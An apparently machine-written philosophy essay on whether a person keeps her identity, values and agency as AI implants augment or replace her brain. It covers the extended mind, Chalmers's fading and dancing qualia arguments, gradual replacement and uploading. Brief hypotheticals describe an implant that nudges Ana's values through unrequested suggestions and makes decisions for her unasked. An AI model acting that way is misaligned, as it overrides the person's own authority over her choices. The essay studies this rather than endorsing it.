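# Whether people keep their identity and values when AI becomes part of their minds

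## The question and the terms it needs

Deep augmentation means joining artificial systems to a person's thinking so closely that the systems do work the brain used to do or could never do. Philosophers usually treat the problems this raises as part of personal identity, the study of what makes someone the person they are and what it takes for them to go on existing. Western philosophers have argued about these questions since antiquity, often with life after death in mind. Brain implants and AI systems extend the questions to living people whose thinking has been partly taken over by a machine. Nobody has yet undergone the stronger forms of augmentation, so the debate relies largely on invented cases, with some evidence from milder real ones involving patients with electrodes in their brains, people with brain injuries, and ordinary users of AI programs.

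### Ana's implant

Suppose Ana, a teacher with a slowly advancing brain disease, receives an implant that links her brain to an AI system. At first, the system only answers her questions. Ana silently asks it which year she moved house, and the year comes to her. Her brain works as it did before, but some of her information is now stored outside it. She still asks the questions and judges whether to believe the answers.

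A year later, the system makes suggestions without being asked. It completes Ana's sentences before she has found the words, and proposes holiday plans before she has thought about any. She can refuse, but that takes effort, while accepting takes almost none. This time, the change is in where a thought starts. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the word "midtended" for this kind of thinking with generative AI. Such thinking falls between creation that a person intends and steers from within, and processes that extend beyond the organism.

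Then the disease destroys some tissue, and surgeons replace it with artificial parts that take in the same signals and send out the same signals in return. If the parts work well, Ana notices nothing. But until now she could have had the implant removed and carried on much as before, whereas from this point removing it would take away some of her capacity to think.

In the end, artificial parts do 95 percent of the processing. That figure measures how much processing each part does, but not what the processing is for. The remaining 5 percent might include everything Ana cares about, or little more than the control of her breathing.

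Ana's story mixes two kinds of change. Coupling adds an artificial system that exchanges signals with a brain that stays in place, as in the answering and the suggesting. Gradual replacement substitutes artificial parts for brain parts in small steps while the person goes on living and thinking, as in the repair. Either could produce the 95 percent figure. If Ana's brain stays whole, the artificial system must do 19 times as much processing as her brain does. If the total amount of processing stays constant, artificial parts must have taken over 95 percent of her brain's work. Coupling leaves a complete human brain inside a much larger system, while replacement on this scale leaves only a remnant, so an argument that reassures Ana about coupling may not reassure her if her brain has been replaced in this way.

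Real devices are still near the beginning of this story. Neuralink is the implant company co-founded by Elon Musk, who expects humans and machines to become one, according to Vance in *The Merge*. It had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Its main product, which no regulator has approved, records activity in the brain areas that control the hands and arms and turns it into commands for a computer. RBC-Ukraine's *Управління iPhone силою думки* describes a recent test in which a participant silently spoke the words "Hey Neuralink" and then a command, which Grok, an AI agent from xAI, carried out on a connected computer. One person has tried these prototypes, and the company has published no detailed figures on their speed, accuracy or reliability, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią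 sterować* (2026). The test resembles Ana's first months, in that a person makes a request to an AI system without moving a muscle. However, the signals only travelled out of the participant's brain, and the test did not place a memory or a plan there or replace lost tissue.

### Same person, same values, still deciding

We can ask three questions about Ana at any stage: whether she is the same person, whether she has the same values, and whether she is still the one making her decisions. Her values are what she cares about and would, on reflection, use to judge her own desires and choices. The three questions can have different answers, though people don't separate them in everyday talk. A worried sister who says "she isn't herself" might mean that the answer to any of them is no.

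Suppose the system's suggestions, each of them harmless, lead Ana over ten years from caring most about her pupils to caring most about her standing in the profession. The younger Ana would have hated this change. She is still the same woman, with the same living brain and an unbroken history, but her values have changed.

Now suppose that a machine scans Ana and builds a perfect duplicate in the next room, leaving her unharmed. The duplicate loves the same people and would make the same sacrifices for them. It has all of Ana's values, but it is not Ana, because she is still in the scanner.

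Or suppose that she is the same person and has kept her values, and the system models them accurately enough to act on them without being asked. It answers her letters, chooses her doctor and turns down a job on her behalf, each time as she would have done, and she learns of it afterwards. Her life still goes according to her values, but she isn't the one making these decisions.

The duplicate also shows that "same" can mean two things. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing, and exact likeness is sharing every feature. Ana's duplicate is like her but is not her. Ana at sixty is the same person she was at six, though she is not much like that child. Ana also can't be identical to each of two people in different rooms, because those two would then have to be identical to each other. In ordinary speech, "She's been a different person since the accident" means that she has changed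 a great deal, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, such a remark presupposes that she still exists. The question of identity is whether Ana still exists, while how far her character has changed is a separate question that mostly belongs with her values.

### What would make a later person Ana

Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century hold some version of the psychological view, which says that a future being is Ana if it inherits her mental life in the right way, including her memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity to reason. This inheritance is usually called psychological continuity, and it consists of overlapping chains of direct psychological links. At seventy Ana may remember nothing of being seven, but she remembers being fifty, and at fifty she remembered being thirty, and so on back. The direct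 links, called psychological connectedness, fade with time, and the philosopher Derek Parfit gave them a large role in his account of what matters in survival. The view's appeal comes from an imaginary operation. If surgeons moved Ana's brain into another body, the person who woke up would remember Ana's life and believe she was Ana, and most people feel that she would be right.

The phrase "in the right way" is the hard part of the definition. If someone copied the whole contents of Ana's brain into another brain, as one copies a computer drive, and wiped the original, Sydney Shoemaker would say that Ana had moved to a new body. Peter Unger would disagree, though both defend the psychological view. Their disagreement bears directly on Ana's later stages, when artificial parts come to carry her memories and preferences through a process that no brain has ever used.

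On the biological view, Ana is a human organism and lasts as long as the organism does, whatever happens to her mind. This fits every real case in which people agree that someone has survived, because an organism has survived too. It also fits the thought that Ana was once a foetus, which had no psychology for anyone to inherit. And it avoids a problem for the psychological view. Human organisms seem to think, so if Ana is not the organism in her chair, there are apparently two thinkers in the chair. The biological view is harder to accept in the transplant case, where its defender has to say that the surgeons gave somebody else a new organ, as with a liver, and that Ana stayed behind without it.

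The biological view allows for more augmentation than it seems to. If the brain is one organ among others, Ana might survive having hers replaced with an artificial one, even if she lost her memories, as long as her body went on living as a single organism. On this view, she would not survive as a copy of her mind in a computer, because there would be no organism.

On the further-fact view, Ana's survival is a fact over and above any amount of bodily or mental continuity, and some defenders locate that fact in a soul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related view, anticriterialism, on which continuity is evidence of survival but may be neither sufficient nor necessary for it. If something like this is true, Ana could pass every test of memory and character after the last operation and it might still be an open question whether she had survived, and it is hard to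 see what examination could settle it.

None of these theories settles what a mind can be made of. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays, meaning its causal relations to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the standard example of pain, the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. On this view, any state that plays this role is pain, whether it occurs in silicon or in nerve cells. The main materialist rival, the identity thesis, holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state, which seems to rule out mental states in silicon.

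Ana's repaired tissue is a small functional isomorph, a system whose parts have the same causal relations as the parts of the original, whatever they are made of. If functionalists are right, its activity can be as much a part of thinking as the activity of the tissue it replaced. It doesn't follow that the thinking is Ana's, because functionalism is a theory of what a belief is, and someone can accept it while holding that Ana is an organism.

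### Otto's notebook

If the role is what counts, location may not be. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, applied this thought to coupling, with a story about two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere and walks there too. Inga plainly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. The argument that Otto did as well goes like this:

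1. What makes a piece of information a belief is the part it plays in guiding action.
2. The entry in the notebook plays that part for Otto, as memory does for Inga.
3. The remaining differences are shallow, and treating the skull as decisive would assume the very point in dispute.
4. So Otto had the belief before he looked, and the notebook holds part of it.

Otto's twin is identical to him from the skin inwards, but the twin's notebook has the wrong address, so he walks to 51st Street. The difference between their beliefs therefore has to lie outside their bodies.

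Under this view, called the extended mind thesis, an external device can be part of a person's mind if it plays the role that an inner process would play. Being within reach isn't enough. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without it where it would be relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically believes what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed each entry at some time in the past, but Clark and Chalmers doubt whether belief requires this. They conclude that the self extends too, so Otto is best understood as organism and notebook together, and interfering with the notebook might be as serious as interfering with him.

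While Ana's implant only answers, it meets these conditions at least as well as a notebook does. Once it starts suggesting plans, the conditions fit badly. She never endorsed the plans, so the doubtful fourth feature is missing. She may trust the system a great deal, which makes it a candidate for being part of her mind but also lets a plan she never examined turn into something she does. Clark himself later concluded, in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (White, Clark and colleagues, 2025), that the old conditions suit smart homes and classrooms poorly, because the technology there learns about its users in the background, without an explicit interface or any deliberate act on their part.

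Facal argues in *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization* that someone with an implant like Ana's could keep continuous memories while the links between her earlier and later intentions weaken, if she absorbs intentions that began in the machine and never reflects on them. He therefore proposes that survival requires a stable structure of beliefs, reasons and intentions that a unified agent endorses. This would revise the psychological view of identity, and it has drawbacks. People absorb intentions from spouses and advertisers without reflection, and nobody thinks this threatens their existence. The proposal also makes Ana's existence depend on how well she governs herself, while the example of the system that answers her letters suggests treating the two separately.

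The best-known objection to the extended mind comes from Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that one thing can be causally coupled to another without being part of it, as the nerve cells that drive a muscle are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. Otto's close interaction with his notebook therefore doesn't settle whether the notebook is part of his mind. Settling that requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. On their account, cognition involves content that, unlike the meaning of ink marks, doesn't derive from social convention. They also argue that, on the evidence, processes of the relevant kind occur only inside brains.

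Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replied that the two sides were largely addressing different points and that the case for the extended mind still held. He seems to be right that the argument about Otto avoids the fallacy, since it rests on the role the notebook plays and not merely on the fact that Otto is coupled to it. The charge does apply to looser reasoning. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point to AI's growing share in people's attention, reasoning and decisions, and urge designers to model it as part of the user's self. Adams and Aizawa could accept that this share is growing and still ask why taking part in these processes makes AI part of the self.

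As part of their evidence that devices process information differently from brains, Adams and Aizawa noted that phones, computers and DVD players could not handle language or recognise faces across changing conditions. Machines now do both, though it is still disputed whether anything in them has meaning of its own, apart from what people read into it. The objection is also weaker later in Ana's story, because Adams and Aizawa present the limit as a contingent fact about existing brains and tools. Unlike Otto's notebook, which works nothing like the tissue in his head, Ana's replacement parts do the causal work of the tissue she lost.

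### What philosophers think

In 2020 the PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers about many of these questions. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the figures for 1,785 respondents, not all of whom answered every question. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so some rows add up to more than 100 percent.

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Other | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | psychological view 43.65%, biological view 19.07%, further-fact view 14.86% | 31.58% | 1,615 |
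| Mind uploading (a digital emulation replaces the brain) | survival 27.46%, death 54.23% | 18.80% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter (new matter) | survival 35.24%, death 40.06% | 25.52% | 1,575 |
| Extended mind | yes 51.26%, no 37.08% | 12.08% | 952 |
| Consciousness | functionalism 33.04%, dualism 21.96%, identity theory 13.33% | 29.12% | 1,020 |

These numbers only measure opinion, so they can't settle the question, but they give a sense of where the disagreement lies. The psychological view has far more support than the idea that anyone survives uploading, so many people who hold it presumably think either that an emulation inherits a mind in the wrong way or that it has no mind at all. The second doubt may also explain why a smaller share of respondents believe we would survive uploading than believe we would survive the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys the traveller and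 builds a replica from new matter, since the replica has a biological brain. But different numbers of people answered the two questions, so the eight-point gap shouldn't be given much weight. The question about uploading also doesn't specify whether the emulation takes over all at once or, as with Ana, one small part at a time.

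## Whether consciousness would last through gradual replacement of neurons

Whether Ana survives the replacement of her brain depends partly on whether anyone would still be having experiences afterward. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. They use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of its experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. In their terms, a zombie Ana would behave exactly like Ana but have no experiences. No instrument detects consciousness directly, and asking Ana whether she was conscious wouldn't settle the question, because a zombie Ana would also insist that she was.

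Arguments about whether a system organised like a brain would be conscious used to end in conflicting intuitions. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised in the pattern of a brain's neurons, and found it bizarre that such a crowd could have a mind. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replied that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should have one, yet they do. He used gradual replacement to move the argument beyond these intuitions.

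### One neuron at a time

In the thought experiment, surgeons replace a single neuron with a silicon chip. Sensors pick up the electrical and chemical signals that would have reached the neuron. The chip computes what the neuron would have done and sends the matching signals to its neighbours, so they behave as before. The surgeons then replace the neuron next door. Two adjacent chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeons remove the sensors between them. As the patch of silicon grows, biochemistry remains only around its edge, until eventually none is left. If glia, the brain's other cells, turn out to matter to the processing, the surgeons replace those too.

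Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a version in which a tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron and monitors the neuron's behaviour and connections until it can simulate them well enough to take over. The robot then moves on to the next neuron. The processing might happen inside the head, or in an outside computer that communicates with the brain by radio. The whole process could take hours or years.

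The procedure preserves what Chalmers calls functional organisation, which is specified by the number of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components. It doesn't depend on what the components are made of. Chalmers wants the description to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough. He then argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at this level of detail, has exactly the same experiences.

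### Fading qualia

He argues by supposing the opposite, that the finished silicon brain has no experiences. In his example, the patient has a bad headache and is watching a basketball game throughout the replacement, with a roaring crowd and bright red and yellow uniforms. The patient's consciousness must then disappear along the way, either at a single step or bit by bit.

Chalmers finds a sudden loss of consciousness the least plausible outcome. Replacing a single neuron with a chip would have to end a whole field of experience, and surgeons could switch that experience on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip. If the crucial part were a larger component, surgeons could replace it in ten smaller pieces, and the same question would arise for each piece. Either the loss spreads over many steps or it depends on one neuron, or even a few molecules. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law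 with the sudden jump that the second option requires.

Sebastián and Martínez (2024) tried to use an equation to defend the idea that consciousness could disappear suddenly as neurons are gradually replaced. H measures how vivid experience is, L corresponds to the number of active neurons, and H changes over time at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵. As L falls, the vivid steady value of H declines smoothly until L reaches −1/4, where H is about 0.71. Below that point the only steady value is zero, so H falls to zero. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that H still passes through every value on its way down, so the patient would have faded experiences, if only for a while.

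The remaining possibility is that consciousness fades gradually. Chalmers calls the patient at the halfway stage Joe. Joe sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels only a twinge in his head. But his functional organisation hasn't changed, so he still exclaims at the colours and complains about the noise. If beliefs are functional states, he also believes what he says. A person falling asleep, by contrast, loses abilities along with experience and doesn't go on judging that he is wide awake. Joe would be rational and conscious but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, which Chalmers thinks is very unlikely. He concludes that the experiences don't fade, and that the final silicon brain has them too.

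Tepid pink may be a poor example of fading because, as a post on downes.ca (2024) points out, a pink experience differs in content from a red one but is no less an experience. Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on this example, though. In the later version, he describes the loss as a drop in complexity, for instance from full colour vision to black and white.

Chalmers's argument is about what is plausible under the actual laws of nature, and he accepts that zombies are conceivable. It also has consequences that many people will find hard to accept. If surgeons replaced each neuron with a tiny person who did its work, the result would be much like Block's crowd, and Chalmers accepts that it would be conscious.

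### Dancing qualia

Even if the silicon brain is conscious, its experiences might differ from the old brain's. For example, apples that used to look red might look blue. A patient halfway to that state wouldn't be wrong about how vivid or varied his experiences were, so the fading argument doesn't apply, and Chalmers needed a different argument to rule out this kind of change.

Suppose that replacing all of a patient's neurons with silicon would turn his red experiences blue, and that the replacement happens a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. At the earlier of those stages, the patient is given a spare silicon circuit that does the same work as the tenth of his brain due to be replaced next, and a switch determines which of the two is connected to the rest of his brain. When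 someone flips the switch back and forth while he stares at an apple, his experience of the apple changes from red to blue and back. He doesn't notice, because the rest of his brain goes on just as it would have if nobody had touched the switch.

Joe was wrong about a state that changed slowly, but this patient misses a striking change in what he is attending to, which Chalmers judged in 1995 to be much harder to accept. The switch can also be used against the idea that experience is lost, since flipping it would then make experience jump between vivid and faint. Chalmers added that if the material made this kind of difference, the molecular changes that go on constantly in ordinary brains might already be changing everyone's experience without their noticing. According to Mogensen, he has since changed his mind and now prefers the argument about fading.

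Chalmers himself lists gaps in the switching argument. It can't rule out a change in experience so mild that it could happen in a few steps, each too small to notice. The argument also requires the switched part of the brain to be small, because switching half a brain might create a new person, and it wouldn't be surprising if that person noticed no change.

Chalmers remarks that someone could in principle carry out the experiment, but that there would be no point because the subject would certainly report that nothing had changed. He expects this report to be hard to dispute. His critics think it would be very weak evidence because we already know what the subject would say.

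### What the patient's report is worth

John Searle described the halfway patient differently. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice, which he can't control, say that he sees a red object. His experience shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays the same, and he knows this is happening. Chalmers replied that the patient's knowledge and horror would have to correspond to some change in his brain, but his remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have without the replacements. Searle's version is therefore possible only if beliefs can be independent of everything physical. The reply seems right, but it doesn't rule out a patient who is going blind without knowing it.

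The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed using gradual replacement to test whether silicon can support consciousness. In her chip test, a chip takes over the work of one small brain region, and the subject introspects to check whether any experience is missing. If none is, the surgeons move on to the next region. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test does not help the people it is meant for. Someone needs the test only if they suspect that silicon can imitate the brain's processing without any experience, and that suspicion is also a reason to distrust the subject's report.

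They illustrate this with a deliberately crude model of introspection. Suppose a module in the brain checks for conscious thirst by querying region B, and a chip has replaced region B. If the chip works as designed, it returns the signal that region B would have returned. The module registers thirst, and the subject sincerely reports it, whether or not he feels any. The report therefore can't show that the experience is still there.

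Schwitzgebel later applied the objection to Chalmers's argument, in a post that downes.ca reproduces. Someone who doubts that silicon can be conscious already distrusts a fully silicon brain's claim to be conscious. A patient partway through the replacement makes claims using much the same machinery, so the doubter has little reason to trust those either. The patient may be introspecting wrongly, or not introspecting at all if real introspection requires experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, had already argued that introspection could miss a real change in the switching case too.

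Chalmers partly answers this by claiming that rational, conscious beings don't make mistakes this large about their own experience, so he isn't simply taking the patient's word for it. He distinguishes Joe, who is partway through the replacement, from the zombie at the end, which has no conscious subject to be mistaken. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, but Chalmers attributes this to impaired reasoning, and Joe reasons as well as anyone. Mogensen reports Block's objection that Joe's introspection is failing badly, which looks like an impairment. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organisation is intact assumes that this organisation is what matters.

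Block and Schwitzgebel seem to have the stronger argument. The rule that rational people notice large changes in their experience comes from observing people whose brains were made entirely of neurons, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a mixed brain. Still, the sceptical position has a real weakness, because it implies that someone can be sane, attentive and hopelessly wrong about how much his head hurts.

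Mogensen uses an analogy to argue that gradual replacement need not include a stage at which someone is definitely conscious but badly mistaken about their experience. Admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is clearly never a bronze of anyone else. If consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, then as silicon replaces neurons it may become unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. It would then be unclear whether Joe, whose neurons are being replaced, is still having his original vivid experience, but clear that he isn't having a dimmer one.

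This reply depends on two controversial assumptions. The first is that consciousness has borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find counterintuitive. The second is that no part of an experience can disappear while the rest remains. Otherwise, surgeons could replace the visual areas first and produce someone who was conscious, blind and unaware of being blind.

### Whether a chip can do everything a neuron does

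Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, deny that a system's function determines its experience. They think consciousness depends on how much the parts of a physical system constrain one another as a whole. A network with feedback loops could therefore be conscious while one without them was not, even if both responded identically to every input. Chalmers requires more than identical responses, since each chip must have the same causal relations as the neuron it replaces, and silicon wired like a brain might satisfy both sides. The conflict is sharper when an outside computer does the processing, because the program then has the brain's structure but the circuits running it don't, and under the theory consciousness depends on the circuits. Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that the theory's supporters could still use the chip test for a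 more modest purpose, to check that replacement parts preserve the organisation they care about.

In *Human Mind and Its Carriers*, Vasilyev (2021) finds a hidden premise in Chalmers's argument, that consciousness contributes nothing to behaviour beyond what physical processes contribute. If it does contribute something more, engineers who copy only the physical part can't be sure that the chips will generate consciousness, and without it the patient might start to behave differently. If they also build the missing contribution into the chips, the patient can behave normally without consciousness, and may be a zombie. Vasilyev thinks Chalmers can avoid this problem only if mental processes are identical to physical ones, consciousness has no effects, or some form of mind is present throughout nature, and he doubts all three. Materialists have little trouble accepting the premise, because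 they already hold that conscious processes are physical.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises a more practical doubt about whether a chip could do everything a neuron does. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A digital computer applies a finite set of rules to symbols. Brains may also depend on things this can only approximate, including continuous electromagnetic fields, fine-grained timing and neurotransmitters that diffuse freely through tissue. Some biological functions, such as metabolism, require a particular kind of material. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, a podcast page about Seth's ideas, adds that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include it. A chip that passes on the right electrical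 signals might therefore leave out part of what the neuron did.

Chalmers answered this kind of worry in 1995. If silicon can't do what neurons do, he argued, there are no silicon isomorphs, and his principle still stands because it is only about isomorphs. He also saw little evidence that the function of neurons is uncomputable. His reply protects the principle but doesn't help Ana, who needs parts that somebody can build. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems, in which case artificial parts could have them too. Seth thinks that conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. If so, Ana's surgeons might need something closer to artificial tissue than to a digital chip.

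### Why an enhancing implant is a different case

Chalmers's argument works only if the replacement parts function exactly like the originals. In *Mind Uploading*, he explicitly assumes that functional isomorphs of a brain are possible in order to ask whether they would be conscious, and he applies his conclusion to partly replaced brains only under the same condition. Joe, the subject of his thought experiment, doesn't notice that his consciousness is fading because every part of his brain, old or new, does exactly what the original would have done.

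An enhancing implant can't meet this condition, because people would want it to make the brain do something new. If surgeons give Ana a faster memory and a circuit that completes her plans, her functional organisation changes, and her experience may change with it. Even if silicon can support consciousness, some of the thinking she used to do consciously might move into circuits that do it without any experience. Schneider points out that skilled drivers already handle much of their driving this way.

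Ana's reports would also be harder to interpret. If the implant were a perfect copy, its design would guarantee that she reported no change. After an enhancement, she might well say that the world seemed duller or brighter, but the implant would also have altered the processes that produce her judgements about her experience.

Surgeons could instead work in two stages, first replacing her brain with an exact copy and then upgrading the copy. Chalmers's argument covers only the copying. If it is sound, the material of the upgraded copy would not prevent it from being conscious. Chalmers says his principle leaves open which kinds of organisation give rise to experience, so it does not settle whether the upgraded copy would be conscious or what its experiences would be like.

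## Whether the person would survive gradual replacement

Even if Ana's finished silicon brain is conscious, it might belong to someone else, as her scanned duplicate's brain did. Showing that Ana survives therefore requires a separate argument.

Chalmers offers one argument for and one against the view that a person would survive uploading, which in his usage can happen piece by piece or all at once.

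### A hundred months

Each month, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same work. After 100 months he has no neurons left. Chalmers calls the patient Dave1 after the first month, Dave2 after the second, and so on, and assumes that he stays conscious throughout. The argument then runs:

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the Dave of the month before.
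2. If that is true of every month, Dave100 is the same person as the original Dave.
3. So Dave100 is Dave.

The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity: if a is b and b is c, then a is c. A critic therefore has to reject the first premise and hold that Dave died in some particular month. But the surgeons could divide that month's work into smaller steps, down to one neuron at a time, and the critic would then have to claim that replacing a single neuron can kill someone. People lose neurons all the time and don't expect the loss of one more to kill them.

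Chalmers then gives a second argument, in which Dave is awake while surgeons replace his neurons one at a time over a few hours:

1. Replacing a neuron, or a small group of them, doesn't interrupt consciousness from one moment to the next.
2. If nothing interrupts it from one moment to the next, it is continuous through the whole process.
3. If it is continuous through the whole process, there is a single stream of consciousness.
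4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person survives.

This argument gives a positive reason to think that Dave is still there, whereas the first relied on each change being small. It also assumes more. Its first premise needs support from something like the fading qualia argument, and anyone who thinks that Dave is an organism will reject its fourth premise.

Keith Wiley, a board member of Carboncopies, which promotes work on uploading, thinks the stream of consciousness matters much less. In *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, Wiley (2019) points out that sleep and general anaesthesia interrupt it. He also describes people who drowned in freezing water and were revived from body temperatures of about 13°C. By his account, brain activity stops at around 21°C, yet nobody treats these patients as replacements for the people who drowned. The cases are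 good evidence that someone can survive without an unbroken stream. They don't refute Chalmers's argument, which requires only that an unbroken stream is enough for survival. In each case the same brain started working again, which is consistent with the view that survival depends on keeping one's brain.

### BioDave and DigiDave

The opposing argument begins with a scan that leaves Dave unharmed. A computer runs a conscious copy of him, called DigiDave, while BioDave still has the original brain. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave.

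1. If the original brain survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
3. So Dave does not survive a destructive scan as DigiDave.

Some philosophers reject the second premise because they think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave was gone. The drawback is that DigiDave's identity depends on what happened to somebody else's body. Rejecting the first premise is harder, because BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave as DigiDave, and they can't both be him. Chalmers thinks an optimist's best option is to treat the case as fission, in which one person divides into two, and to accept Parfit's idea that survival may not require identity.

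None of this directly undermines the claim that Dave would survive replacement over a hundred months. But Chalmers then speeds up the surgery from years to hours, minutes and seconds, until the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which looks very much like a destructive scan. If speed makes no difference, Dave survives that too, and one of the two arguments must be unsound. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that people would survive the gradual procedure, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He also expects most people to accept that they would survive once friends have had the surgery and report that nothing has changed. Those reports would explain why the belief spread, but they wouldn't support it, because the friends would say the same thing if they were new people with old memories.

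### Heaps and ships

The argument about the hundred months resembles an ancient puzzle called the sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Perhaps Dave's survival is also a matter of degree, so that each month's Dave largely survives as the next month's, but the original Dave hardly survives at all as Dave100. Or there might be no fact about whether Dave57 is Dave.

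Chalmers replies that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so if gradual replacement were slowly killing Dave, it might be slowly killing everyone. This works against critics who object only to the loss of the original matter, but it has less force against those who think that replacing living tissue with silicon is a different sort of change. Those critics still need a reason to believe that Dave100 is someone else. Everyone agrees that a single grain of sand isn't a heap, but there is no such agreement that Dave100 isn't Dave, so the argument's resemblance to the sorites paradox doesn't refute it.

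Gradual change is more worrying when it enhances the brain than when it only replaces parts of it. Chalmers thinks a person could survive a complete overhaul of their mind if each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the last. But while the chips in Dave's head don't change his character, a long series of enhancements could leave little of a person's original character, and a critic could then point to a clear difference between the mind at the start and the mind at the end.

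In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues that survival, like most natural phenomena, could have borderline cases. Many people find it impossible to believe that their own survival could be a matter of degree. It seems to them that a headache tomorrow will either be theirs or not. Weber traces this conviction to the fact that people imagine their future from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline case of an experience. He argues that this is a limit on imagination, so it doesn't rule out borderline cases of survival.

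Philosophers often compare Dave to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one over many years. Most people say it remains the same ship. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes added a collector who keeps the old planks and puts them back together in their original order. Now there are two ships, one with the unbroken history and the other with all the original wood, and they can't both be the ship that Theseus sailed.

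Surgeons could in principle do the same with Dave's neurons, keeping them alive and reassembling them in another skull. Gradual replacement would then also produce a second candidate for being Dave, which weakens the common objection that scanning can't preserve a person because it could leave the original behind. Unlike the rebuilt ship, the reassembled brain might have memories that don't fit together, because it would combine tissue removed in the first month with tissue removed in the ninety-ninth.

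The comparison between the ship and Dave fails because only Dave's case leaves something unknown. Someone who has followed every plank knows everything about the two ships, and a harbour official could decide which of them keeps the name. But if Dave learns that one of the two later patients will be in agony, an official ruling about the name "Dave" wouldn't tell him whether to expect the pain. Chalmers likewise finds it natural to regard the question about the ship as partly verbal, and doubts how far a verdict on ships applies to people.

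### Whether speed matters

Many people would accept gradual replacement over a hundred months but refuse scan-and-copy, in which technicians freeze, slice and scan the brain, then build an artificial one from the data. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this is inconsistent. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They connect the two through a third procedure, instant replacement, in which artificial neurons first learn the behaviour of their biological neighbours and then all take over at once.

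1. Scan-and-copy differs from instant replacement only in distance, and distance doesn't matter.
2. Instant replacement differs from slow replacement only in speed, and speed doesn't matter.
3. So a person survives both scan-and-copy and slow replacement, or neither.

Wiley and Koene support the first step by noting that even a chip inside the head sits roughly 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. Anyone who thinks a jump of microns is safe but a jump of metres is fatal must name a cut-off or accept that a brain built at some middle distance is, say, 30 percent the old person and 70 percent a new one. They add that the tiny jumps inside one head total hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. The argument about cut-offs doesn't need that total, which proves little, since a company of a thousand soldiers moves only one step when each soldier takes one step forward.

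The second step relies on the same dilemma. Replacing the whole brain in 100 days would already mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and any critical speed above that would seem arbitrary. No test could show that the surgeons had exceeded it, because the finished brain would be the same either way. Wiley and Koene conclude that we should by default accept the simpler theory, in which speed does not matter.

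This second step is the weak one because it relies only on what the finished brain is like. Two things can be exactly alike but have different histories, and history usually determines which thing something is. Weber observes that a perfect duplicate with no causal connection to him wouldn't even be a candidate for being him. He adds that the speed of replacement seems to matter for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over twenty years is the same car, but if mechanics threw away every part one afternoon and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would have a different car.

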